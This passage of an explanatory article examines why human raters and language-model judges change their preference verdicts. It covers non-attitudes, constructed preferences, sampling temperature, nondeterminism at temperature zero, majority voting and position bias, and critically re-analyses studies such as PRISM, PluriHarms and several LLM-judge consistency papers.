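By analogy, a rater might choose the short necklace answer in a direct comparison and still give the long one a higher score. But these experiments changed the form of the question, which an exact repeat does not do. Construction can therefore explain the change between Monday and Friday only if something else differed, such as the pairs the rater had just seen.

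The political scientist John Zaller proposed a mechanism that needs no such change. In his model, people hold many considerations on a subject and answer from whichever ones come to mind, so a different sample of considerations produces a different answer. This is close to Thurstone's model, but it also explains where the fluctuation comes from. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) summarises Zaller's model in its discussion of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training of chatbots on preference labels.

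### Answers without an opinion

The rater may have no view about the necklace answers. In 1964 Philip Converse, another political scientist, reported that when surveys asked the same people the same policy questions months apart, the correlation between their answers was close to zero for many people and many issues. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, he concluded that these people had no stable attitude to measure. They answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

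A rater with a non-attitude has no opinion about which answer is better, whereas an indifferent rater has weighed the two answers and found them equal. Both might choose a tie option, so distinguishing them would require a separate "no opinion" option. Adding "don't know" to a survey greatly changes the distribution of answers. Verdicts given without an opinion should also be unrelated to the rater's other verdicts, and should match when repeated no more often than chance.

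Average self-agreement can't show how common non-attitudes are, since fixed opinions on some pairs and pure guesses on others can produce the same figure as moderate wavering on every pair.

### Changing the answer on purpose

People may also vary their answers deliberately. Agranov and Ortoleva asked their students seven of the questions again, this time three times in a row, and told them about the repetition in advance. The students could hardly have forgotten an answer they had given seconds earlier, but 71% still changed at least one, compared with 90% when the repeats were far apart. They spent a median of 7 seconds on a hard question the first time and 2 seconds on each repeat, barely long enough to move the mouse, so they were probably not reconsidering the question.

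Of the 52 students who had changed an answer, 41 said they had done it on purpose, most often to spread their risk. In another test, 29% of all the students paid about five cents at least once to have a computer toss a coin for them. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) reviews later work and reports that people also want to randomise in choices about time, social preferences and games.

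Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, accept that people randomise when an experiment makes that option obvious, but deny that this explains why answers change in ordinary retests. Agranov and Ortoleva had argued that closeness in value couldn't account for their results. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply that the average payoffs of the two gambles were within 7.25 tokens of each other in each hard question and at least 15 tokens apart in the easy ones. The hard questions were therefore largely the ones where the gambles were close in value.

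In one experiment, researchers asked 103 people to choose between the gambles in each of 37 pairs, four times per pair, and used separate choices to estimate how much each person valued each gamble. People chose less consistently when the estimated values were closer. The same people then said what mixture of the two gambles they would like, from all of one to all of the other in steps of a quarter. If they had been randomising on purpose, these mixtures should have matched their earlier choices, but the researchers rejected that hypothesis statistically. In a further experiment, participants who could pay for a coin toss did so only 4.5% of the time.

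The reply seems right about unannounced repeats, but closeness alone can't explain why people change their answers. None of Agranov and Ortoleva's students wavered between a guaranteed 98 tokens and a guaranteed 103, a difference of only 5, but almost half wavered between two gambles whose average payoffs differed by 7.25. Thurstone's model can explain this, because a guaranteed sum leaves almost nothing to misjudge and so its dispersion is tiny. Two chatbot answers that differ only by one spelling mistake would likewise be close in quality but easy to rank.

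Raters probably seldom randomise on purpose when labelling preferences. Varying choices to spread risk makes sense when money depends on a gamble, but a rater gains nothing obvious by alternating between a short answer and a long one. They would also have to remember what they chose days earlier.

### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

The two verdicts on the necklace answers fit all seven explanations. Each explanation predicts something more that a researcher could check.

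| Explanation | What happened | Further evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy perception | The answers' apparent quality fluctuated | Verdicts are slower and less consistent on closer pairs |
| Indifference | The rater picked arbitrarily both times | The rater calls a tie if allowed, and a tiny improvement to one answer settles the choice |
| Lapse of attention | The rater misread or misclicked | Verdicts also change on clear pairs, and the rater corrects them when asked to check |
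| Shifting criterion | Brevity mattered more on Monday | The rater favoured short answers on other pairs that day, and a stated criterion restores consistency |
| Constructed preference | Something drew attention to length or detail | Verdicts change with the wording, the format or the preceding pairs |
| No opinion | The rater had no view on either day | The rater selects "no opinion" if allowed, and repeats match only by chance |
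| Deliberate randomising | The rater chose to vary the answer | Verdicts change even when repeats come one after another, and the rater gives a reason |

Response times are useful mainly alongside other evidence. People usually take longer over close choices, as noisy perception predicts, but a rater torn between two criteria might also be slow. A very quick verdict on two long answers suggests a lapse or a lack of interest. Haste does not seem to explain why students changed their answers about gambles. On nearly all the hard questions, Agranov and Ortoleva found no significant difference in response time between students who changed their answers and those who didn't.

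Asking a rater a third time can show whether changes of mind are lasting. Suppose the rater's first two verdicts on a pair of answers differ. If the rater picks the long answer with a fixed probability p each time, the sequences short, long, long and long, short, long both have probability (1 − p)p². The sequences long, short, short and short, long, short are also equally likely, so the third verdict has the same chance of matching the first as the second, whatever the value of p. A rater whose change of mind is lasting will repeat the second verdict. If third verdicts match the second well over half the time across many such pairs, some of the changes are lasting.

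### Repeated scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for several of these causes in two existing datasets that include some repeated or similar items. In PRISM, people talked to chatbots and scored the answers. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. Both datasets used a 100-point scale.

The researchers used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (36%) were.

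The 15-point cutoff was chosen because it is about one standard deviation of the differences between a person's scores, and it was described as more than ordinary noise. That description is too strong, because if the differences follow a bell curve centred on zero, about 32% of them will exceed one standard deviation in either direction. Rates of 20% and 36% are therefore not surprising.

A more serious problem with the PluriHarms figure is that its 240 inconsistencies include 106 comparisons that the researchers count as correct in their detailed analysis. The figure's 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of those pairs. In the 106 comparisons, the rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher.

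A stricter count in the same paper is more informative. It classed 78 of the 673 comparisons (11.6%) as inconsistent, because the scores differed by more than 30 points on prompts the researchers considered equivalent, or by more than 15 points in the wrong direction on the other prompts. In the most extreme case, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for help manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. But raters as a group scored the first request about 15 points higher, so some may have seen a real difference between the two.

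The PRISM figure of 20% is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that the median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs. The median probably comes from a much larger pool of pairs. At the same similarity threshold, the paper's appendix reports 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and 54.9% of them are inconsistent. The gap could also arise if a few very consistent raters supplied most of the pairs behind the 20% figure, but the appendix points to the larger pool as the cause.

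The larger pool may consist mostly of pairs of different answers to the same prompt. PRISM participants began each conversation by scoring answers from up to four chatbots. Four answers form six pairs, so PRISM's roughly 8,000 conversations would yield up to 48,000 pairs, close to the number in the appendix. If so, the 56% mainly reflects differences in quality between answers and does not support the researchers' conclusion that the typical rater is inconsistent more than half the time.

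Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs to 44 in which the prompt, the answer and the chatbot were identical. The scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. The researchers sorted the pairs into four classes.

| Class | Cases | Example, with one rater's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
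| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact, such as misreading | 4 (9%) | A reply that merely repeated the user's question: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that someone who leads an insurrection is not a good person: 63 and 85 |

It is striking that the rater scored the same few words as both terrible and perfect, but they may have been judging the greeting against whatever other answers were on the screen. A plain greeting might look poor beside a friendlier one and good beside a garbled one. The rater was also giving scores rather than choosing between two answers, and someone who uses the scale erratically could still pick the same winner every time.

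In some of the 44 cases, the rater may have scored both copies of a reply at the same time rather than on separate occasions. After the opening message, PRISM showed participants two answers from the same chatbot side by side, and these could be identical. In one case, a participant thanked the chatbot for its advice, then gave scores of 100 and 50 to identical replies about investing money. The same exchange is unlikely to have occurred in two separate conversations, so the participant probably saw both copies at once. The different scores might then reflect a belief that one answer had to score higher.

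The researchers selected all 44 cases because the scores differed, and they don't report how many identical repeats received similar scores. The cases therefore can't show how often raters contradict themselves or how common non-attitudes are among all labels. The "Hello" scores form three pairs, so a single rater may account for three of the 25 non-attitudes.

The classification also depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. They assumed that nobody could plausibly have a preference about greetings, so their finding that all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar pleasantries were non-attitudes follows almost directly from that assumption. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores. The classes are useful as hypotheses, but the percentages are not reliable estimates of how often each cause occurs.

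### Weak preferences and faulty answers

A rater who changes their answer isn't necessarily making a mistake. Suppose the rater would pick the long necklace answer 75 times in 100. Random-utility models, like the Bradley-Terry model, treat this split as a measurement of a weak preference. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues trace random-utility models back to Thurstone. Without the 25 verdicts for the short answer, the data would set no upper limit on the gap between the two answers' scores.

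Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a model with separate terms for each rater and item could in principle fit the inconsistencies they found, but they object that a single account of noise would hide causes that need different remedies. They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, redesign questions that lead people to construct preferences, and fix tasks that people misread. They doubt that carelessness explains most of the inconsistency, because it persists among raters who pass attention checks and varies with the content.

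A 75-to-25 split looks the same whatever caused it, so developers would need some of the additional observations in the earlier table before they could choose a remedy. With enough labels, a random-utility model already handles a pure non-attitude correctly, because an even split produces a utility gap near zero.

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency skews results rather than only adding random noise. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, so removing them changes some majority verdicts. But this analysis measured inconsistency by comparing how much a person's scores varied among prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied among randomly chosen prompts. It did not use repeated questions. A rater who noticed real differences in harm within a theme would therefore look less consistent than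 one who scored nearly everything on a harmful theme close to 100, which could produce at least part of the 13-point difference.

The random-utility view handles systematic error worst. If the wording of the instructions always leads raters towards longer answers, the effect will appear in the model as a real preference. Ghafouri and colleagues give a related example, in which one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both may repeat every verdict, so a retest would not reveal that they are answering different questions.

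## How often a language-model judge changes its verdict, and why

Researchers can only infer why a person's verdict changed, but a language model's verdicts change mainly because it generates text by random sampling. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token that could come next, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The verdict is a token drawn in the same way, so a judge that leans towards one answer will sometimes pick the other.

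### How temperature sets self-agreement

Whoever runs the judge can make these draws more or less random by setting the temperature, T. The software divides every score by T before turning the scores into probabilities. If only two verdicts are possible and A's score is higher than B's by g, then

P(A) = σ(g/T),

where σ is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. The difference g is the log-odds gap, because at T = 1 it equals the logarithm of the odds of A against B. For a gap of 1, the formula gives:

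| Temperature | Probability of A | Self-agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 79% |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 96% |
| 0 | 1 | 100% |

(At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software simply takes the token with the highest score.)

The gap is the same in every row of the table, so lowering the temperature gives the judge no more information about the two answers. It only makes the judge choose the answer it already favours more often. At T = 0, a judge with a gap of 0.01 repeats its verdict every time, just as a judge with a gap of 5 does, so their verdicts look the same. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty call this "fixed randomness".

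If the judge replies with only a verdict or a score, its user can read the probabilities of the possible replies directly instead of sampling one. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) do this for scores by multiplying each possible score by its probability and adding up the results. A judge that gives 50% to an 8, 30% to a 9 and 20% to a 7 yields a score of 8.1. This separates answers that would often get the same whole number. On sets of pairs where people or GPT-4 had already named the better answer, the weighted scores generally matched that choice at least as often as ordinary scores did, with gains of up to 5 percentage points. One model trained specifically as a judge failed the test because it didn't follow the instruction to output only a number.

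### Reasoning before the verdict

Many judges write an explanation before their verdict, as the MT-Bench prompt asks them to, and every token of the explanation is also drawn at random. Suppose that, for the two answers about gold and silver necklaces in the previous section, 73% of a judge's explanations focus on completeness and end by choosing the long answer, while 27% focus on brevity and choose the short one. Once the explanation is written, the probability of the matching verdict is close to 1, so someone reading that probability would think the judge was certain. Yet the judge's self-agreement is only 61%, which can be discovered only by running the whole judgement again.

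An explanation also affects which verdict the judge gives at T = 0, where the software takes the most probable token at each step. The resulting verdict may differ from the one the judge gives most often when it samples. Suppose an explanation can open with one of three words. "Both" has a probability of 40% and always leads to B, while "Answer" (35%) and "The" (25%) always lead to A. With sampling at T = 1, A wins 60% of the time. At T = 0, every explanation opens with "Both", so B always wins.

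It isn't clear whether reasoning makes real judges less consistent. Yagubyan tried two prompts on ten pairs, one asking for only a label and the other telling the judge to think step by step first. Verdicts generally varied more under the step-by-step prompt, and the majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of 20 cases. But the prompts also differed in other wording, and with only 20 runs per prompt, the majority on an evenly split pair could change by chance. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier added a step-by-step instruction for three judges, and their consistency changed little (Krippendorff's alpha fell by less than 0.02 for each). Two of those judges were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering even without being told to.

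### Why temperature zero is not fully repeatable

Even with no random draw, most commercial services sometimes produce different outputs from the same input, and the underlying reason is rounding. A computer stores a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. With four digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 1000, because rounding removes each 0.4 in turn, but 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 1001. A language model computes an enormous number of such sums for each token.

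Rounding makes results vary only when the order of the additions changes. In the September 2025 blog post "Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference", Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab attributed this variation to batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. The software splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. Many engineers had instead blamed the parallel processors inside a graphics chip (GPU), which may finish their work in an unpredictable order. But as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) summarises the post, the usual GPU operations can give identical results every time if the input has the same shape. Willison (2025) quotes the post's conclusion that nearly all services are unpredictable mainly because their load varies, and batch size with it. A judge's verdict can therefore depend on how many other people are using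 the same server.

He and colleagues rewrote the operations so that batch size no longer affects the order of addition. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the model Qwen3-8B then produced identical output in 1,000 runs, but the server's throughput fell by about 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode that the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on this work. It reduced the loss in throughput to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes generating text normally, then checking it and redoing any part that batch effects changed, so that the server does this extra work only for users who need repeatable output.

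Rounding errors are tiny, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that they can change the chosen token when the top two scores are nearly equal. This should be rare for a one-word verdict, but it is more likely to happen somewhere in a long explanation. If one token in 1,000 is close enough for rounding to change it, a 300-token explanation has a 26% chance of at least one change, and all the text after it may differ. Most such changes probably don't affect the verdict, but on a close pair a different explanation can lead to a different verdict. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that the same errors also shift the probabilities at higher temperatures, although the random draw presumably matters far more there.

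Providers can also change the model itself. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) compared two successive versions of one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, by having each rank ten chatbots. The two versions put about 5 of the 45 pairs of chatbots in opposite orders. Those versions were announced, but a provider can also alter its hardware or software without changing the version name, and users would have no way of knowing. An older Gemini model that Ayyagari had planned to test became unavailable on the service during the study, so nobody can now repeat its verdicts there.

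### Exact repeats at temperature zero

Ayyagari, a researcher at Google, also measured how much judges vary when the version stays the same. Four judges, all running on Google's cloud service, compared answers from the ten chatbots with answers from a fixed reference model. The prompts came from two standard collections, 500 from Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval 2. Each judge made every comparison ten times at T = 0, with the same instructions and the answers in the same order. The table shows how often two runs gave different verdicts, which is one minus self-agreement. A change from a win to a tie counts as a different verdict.

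| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

On Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of comparisons. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, close to the 50% expected from a coin toss. Only about a quarter of these unstable comparisons had just one run that differed from the rest. The splits may have been so even because the judges wrote an explanation before each verdict. A rounding error early in the explanation can change the text that follows, and the result then looks much like ordinary sampling. Ayyagari could observe only the verdicts, not the servers, and so treats rounding as a likely but unproven cause.

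Haiku's near-perfect record may overstate its consistency, because a provider may store replies and return them when the same request arrives again. Ayyagari did nothing to prevent this and therefore describes all the rates as lower bounds. In tests by Norman and colleagues on MT-Bench, single runs differed from the majority verdict about 4% of the time for Haiku 4.5 and 3% for Sonnet 4.6. The two studies used different material and probably different settings, but the reversed ranking suggests that Haiku's apparent consistency is partly due to how the service ran it.

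To save money, Ayyagari ran Gemini with the smallest reasoning budget the service allowed, 128 tokens. More reasoning might make its verdicts more consistent by letting it finish a line of argument, or less consistent by giving rounding errors more tokens to affect. The small budget also seems to have caused a fault in an early trial, where about 24% of Gemini's replies contained no readable verdict, apparently because the model kept repeating itself until it reached the length limit. Ayyagari fixed this for the main study by forcing the replies into a set format.

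No published test seems to have run the newest judges repeatedly both with reasoning fully on and with it off. Norman and colleagues did include more recent models than Ayyagari, and those models had small minority shares on MT-Bench, about 1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2% for Claude Opus 4.6.

A developer who runs an open model privately can avoid other people's traffic. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four small open models each judged 100 pairs twice in the same order, and none changed a verdict. With only 100 pairs, any one judge's true rate of change could still be as high as about 3%. Reversing the order changed between 19 and 47 verdicts per model.

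### Repeats with sampling switched on

Verdicts vary much more when the judge samples its answers. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran Llama 3.1 70B, a version of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 32B three times each on MT-Bench, at a temperature of about 0.6. Qwen 3 was the most consistent, with an alpha of 0.563, but it gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of comparisons. On the other 38.7%, at least two of the three possible pairs of runs disagreed, so Qwen 3's average self-agreement between two runs was at most about 74%.

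All three judges were more consistent on a simpler question, whether a summary contradicted the article it summarised, with alphas of 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79. Haldar and Hockenmaier also turned sampling off for this task and concluded that doing so hurts performance. But accuracy against human labels fell by only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points compared with an average single run, which for each judge is no more than the usual difference between runs. Taking the majority verdict of three sampled runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

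Girrbach and colleagues tested more judges, but had them score single answers. Twelve models scored the answers to 5,000 prompts, ten times per answer, at a temperature of 0.7. For the most consistent judges, 70% to 80% of scores matched the most common score for that answer. For the least consistent, including one trained specifically for judging, only 40% to 50% did.

Many of those changes may be as small as an 8 turning into a 9. But small changes can matter a lot when a developer uses the scores to decide which of two answers is better, because the scores bunch near the top of the scale. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B gave both answers the same score on more than 40% of pairs, and a one-point change to either score would have turned each of those ties into a preference.

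Stureborg and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, reported that judges rating one answer at a time gave inconsistent scores. The same year, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty had three small models choose the best of five answers to each of 55 questions, 100 times at each of five temperatures. They measured consistency with McDonald's omega, a statistic from psychological testing for which 1 means perfect consistency. Omega was 1 at temperature 0 and between 0.42 and 0.80 at the other temperatures, where most of the values were questionable or worse by a common rule of thumb.

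Those values are hard to interpret. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 should make verdicts easier to repeat, yet omega for Llama 3 8B fell on all three sets of questions. An omega of 0.7 over 100 runs would also mean, by the formula for averages in the first section, a correlation of only about 0.02 between single runs, which is hard to believe of a judge at low temperature. The study shows that the verdicts varied, but it can't provide a self-agreement rate to compare with the others.

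### Fifty verdicts on each of 29 pairs

Yagubyan's study used fewer pairs than the others but repeated each one far more often. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judged 29 pairs 50 times each, at the default temperature of 1. One answer in every pair came from GPT-4o-mini and the other from the larger GPT-4o. The pairs were close by design, since both answers were usually good, so the results probably overstate how often judges change their verdicts on ordinary material.

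The mean minority share of 13.6% combines 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Each judge had eight pairs (28%) with a minority share above 20%, and those eight account for about three-quarters of all its departures from its usual verdict. At the other extreme, the pair-by-pair results show 11 pairs on which GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict and 14 on which GPT-4.1-mini never did. (The paper's summary gives 8 and 10, but the pair-by-pair results reproduce the published averages, so they are probably the correct ones.)

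Verdicts seemed to vary more on coding, writing and reasoning than on factual knowledge and role-play, but each category had only two to four pairs and the differences were not statistically significant. The subjects on which verdicts varied also differed between the two judges. On ethics, for instance, the mean minority share was zero for GPT-4o-mini and 27% for GPT-4.1-mini.

The formula from the first section converts the minority share on each pair into self-agreement. Two runs would differ on at least 18% of pairs for either judge, so self-agreement was at most about 82%. Yagubyan's figure of 86% is how often a single run matches the majority verdict.

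Even the 82% is not true self-agreement, because Yagubyan's shuffling of the answers between trials mixes order effects with the random draw.

The same problem affects the test at T = 0, in which each judge compared every pair ten times. The mean minority share fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining inconsistency to rounding and batch effects, but answer order alone could have produced it. If a perfectly repeatable judge always chose the first answer on some pair, its minority share on that pair would average about 38% over ten shuffled trials. GPT-4.1-mini changed its verdict on seven pairs, and its average minority share on those pairs works out at about 33%. That is close to what order effects would produce, but Ayyagari found similarly even splits with the order fixed, so the figure can't identify the cause. A small test of ten trials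 per pair with the answers in a fixed order would have done so.

Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured whichever answer came first, citing the 21 of 29 pairs on which "A" won the majority (p = 0.024). This conclusion depends on what A means, and the paper defines it in two ways. The results section defines A as the answer shown first, while the limitations section defines Response A as the one written by GPT-4o-mini.

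The data fit the second definition better, in which the letters name the answers. GPT-4.1-mini chose A in all 50 trials on 11 pairs and B in all 50 on three others. Under this definition, it preferred the same answer every time, wherever it appeared, and the 21 wins show GPT-4o-mini preferring its own answers rather than a position effect. If the letters named positions, GPT-4.1-mini would have ignored the content of those 14 pairs, always choosing the first answer on some and the second on others. It is also possible that the shuffling failed and GPT-4o-mini's answer always came first. The repeats would then have been exact after all, but nobody could distinguish a preference for the first position from a preference for GPT-4o-mini's answers.

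### How many votes it takes

One remedy for inconsistent verdicts is to run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. To find out how many runs this requires, Yagubyan repeatedly drew random samples from the 50 verdicts on each pair and checked how often a sample's majority matched the majority of all 50.

| Pairs | Votes for a 90% match | Votes for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 11 |
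| Minority share below 10% | 1 | 3 |
| Minority share of 10% or more | 15 | more than 50 |

A single vote matched the majority verdict 86.6% of the time, which follows directly from the mean minority share. Adding votes raises this rate slowly because extra votes do little for the few pairs that split almost evenly. If every pair had a minority share of 13.6%, the majority of 11 votes would match more than 99.8% of the time.

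If a judge picks A 54% of the time, the majority of 11 votes favours A only about 61% of the time, and reaching 95% would take roughly 420 votes. GPT-4o-mini gave its usual verdict exactly 54% of the time on two pairs. Even the 50-vote verdict is not a firm standard for pairs like these, because a fresh set of 50 votes would favour the other answer about a quarter of the time. Voting recovers the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong.

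Yagubyan suggests running every pair 5 to 10 times, then running those that look uncertain 20 to 50 times. This is a better use of money than running every pair 11 times, because most pairs need only one run. But for a developer collecting preference labels, the extra runs seem wasted on a pair where the judge splits 54 to 46. The developer only needs to record that the judge barely prefers one answer, and 10 or 20 runs are enough to show that.

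### Comparing judges with people

The figures for judges can be set beside those for people from the earlier sections, although no two rows used the same pairs.

| Labeller | Temperature | Self-agreement |
|---|---|---|
| WMT annotators, yearly averages | – | about 61% to 74% |
| Chatbot users, after three days | – | 68% |
| Qwen 3 on MT-Bench (*Rating Roulette*) | 0.6 | at most 74% |
| Two OpenAI models on close pairs, order shuffled (Yagubyan) | 1 | at most 82% |
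| Four commercial judges (Ayyagari) | 0 | 90% to 99.9% |

Temperature alone could produce much of the difference in self-consistency between judges and people. If a person and a judge at T = 1 each pick the better-liked of two answers 80% of the time, each has a self-agreement of 68%. Lowering the judge's temperature to 0.5 raises its odds of picking that answer from 4:1 to 16:1, and its self-agreement to 89%. At zero, its self-agreement is 100%, or nearly 100% on a commercial service. These changes make the judge more consistent without giving it any more information about the answers, and human raters have no equivalent setting.

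Any language-model judge can exceed human self-agreement at T = 0, so *Rating Roulette* is mistaken in suggesting that human self-agreement is an upper bound on what to expect from judges. Human retests are still worth collecting because they show how much a careful reader's judgments vary on the same material.

Memory also makes the comparison between human raters and model judges unequal. People can remember their earlier verdicts and repeat them, which inflates their self-agreement. A model judge retains nothing from the pairs it has already judged, so researchers can repeat the test seconds later, provided the service isn't returning stored replies. The model also doesn't get tired or bored.

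Yagubyan's own comparison with people has a different fault. It compares the judges' 86% self-consistency with human agreement rates of 81% and 66%, which measure how often two different people gave the same verdict. The comparable figure for the judges is the 76% of pairs on which the two models' majority verdicts agreed. Even that figure favours the judges, because each majority pooled 50 votes while each person voted once.

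A fair test would give human raters and model judges the same pairs and the same option to call a tie, and would report the judges' results at several temperatures. Any single figure for a judge's self-agreement should be reported with the temperature used.

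## Swapped answers and preference cycles

At temperature zero, a judge almost always repeats its verdict, but it may pick the other answer when their order is swapped. Suppose a judge prefers answer A to answer B by 0.5 in log-odds, and also adds 2 for whichever answer comes first. When A comes first, A's lead is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, so A wins. When B comes first, A's lead is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so B wins. At temperature zero, this judge always picks the first answer, so it has 100% self-agreement and zero swap consistency on this pair.

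At a temperature of 1, the same judge picks A 92% of the time when A comes first and 18% of the time when it comes second. Self-agreement falls to about 78%. Swap consistency rises to 23%, but only because the judge's choices now vary enough to pass some swap tests by chance.

Only pairs with a quality gap smaller than the bonus fail the swap test, so failures should be concentrated among close pairs. If A were better by 3 instead of 0.5, it would lead by 5 in one order and by 1 in the other, winning both.

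If a developer always shows a new model's answers first, the bonus for being shown first is a systematic error, and repeating the comparisons in the same order won't remove it. Shuffling the order turns it into random error. Judging every pair in both orders cancels the bonus if it is constant. For example, if the true gap is 0.5 and the bonus is 2, the two orders give gaps of 2.5 and −1.5, which average to 0.5.

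The four small models in *Will the Judge Flip?* never changed a verdict on exact repeats, but reversing the order of the two answers changed their verdicts on 32% to 50% of 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. On MT-Bench, reversing the order changed 17% to 38% of verdicts.

### Why order affects a language model

Language models use a mechanism called attention to update their representation of each token using other tokens. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces position bias to two features of attention. The first is that each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the first answer can affect how the model represents the second, but not the reverse. The second is the position encoding, which represents how far apart two tokens are. The most common kind weakens the links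 between distant tokens.

In the experiments in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), the one-way flow of information generally favoured earlier text, while the position encoding favoured text near the end. Because these tendencies oppose each other, a judge could favour either position. The paper also describes a related effect, in which some positions attract a great deal of attention whatever words they contain.

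Wang, Zhang and their co-workers also devised a remedy. They let the model use each answer when processing the other, and set the distances between the answers by how relevant each part of the text is to the others instead of by the order in the prompt. They proved that the model's output then can't depend on which answer came first. The change raised judges' accuracy on reasoning problems by 8 to 10 percentage points. It requires extra computation. It also requires access to the model's internals, so customers of a commercial service can't use it.

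Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, looked for the parts of real judges that produce position bias. In 41 open models, they switched off a few attention heads, the units that compute attention in parallel within each layer. This reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% when they switched off heads at random. A few heads therefore account for much of the bias, but roughly half to two-thirds of it remained.

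A judge's internal state can also help predict which verdicts will change when the answers are swapped. *Will the Judge Flip?* trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity just before its first verdict. Given one pair on which the verdict would change and one on which it wouldn't, the classifier gave the pair with the changing verdict a higher risk score 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. A developer might use these scores to decide which pairs to run in both orders, although the paper didn't test how much this would save.

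### The bias varies with the judge and the material

Norman and colleagues measured position bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench by how far one position's share of wins was from 50%. The bias ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. They also tested 16 of the judges by swapping the order of the answers, and the median share of verdicts that changed was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were exceptions, changing fewer verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. The researchers switched off built-in reasoning in several judges, so the results may differ with it on.

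A small net bias doesn't guarantee high swap consistency. A judge that fails the swap test on 40 pairs in 100 has zero net bias if it favours the first position on 20 of them and the second on the other 20. Without ties, however, the percentage of verdicts that change must be at least twice the net bias. The figures for Llama 3.3 70B don't fit this rule, since its bias of 5.7 points would require at least 11.4% of its verdicts to change, but only 7.7% did. The study may have treated ties differently in the two measures or taken them from separate runs.

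The favoured position also varies. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three judges on article summaries and counted the cases where a judge chose the same position in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position in 794 of 795 cases, GPT-4o-mini in 273 of 300, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 68 of 106. However, Norman and colleagues measured a net bias of only 4.1 points for Haiku on MT-Bench.

A single judge's position bias can reverse between tasks. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six judges compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality. When GPT-5.4-mini failed the swap test, it favoured the first option 97% of the time on the school texts but only 3% of the time on the essays. A correction worked out on one set of material could therefore make the bias worse on another.

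Judging each pair in both orders counters position bias without requiring knowledge of its direction. When Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 judges, averaging over the two orders raised agreement with human labels on seven of eight benchmarks. The exception was LLMBar, a set of pairs designed so that the worse answer looks better on the surface. Agreement on LLMBar fell from 48% to 46% because position bias had partly masked a preference for longer answers.

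### The Sage test

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study of swap consistency. Its test, Sage, uses 650 questions from an existing benchmark and from real conversations with chatbots. Each question has six answers, which form 15 pairs, and the judge compares every pair in both orders. The judge explains its reasoning before each verdict and may call a tie.

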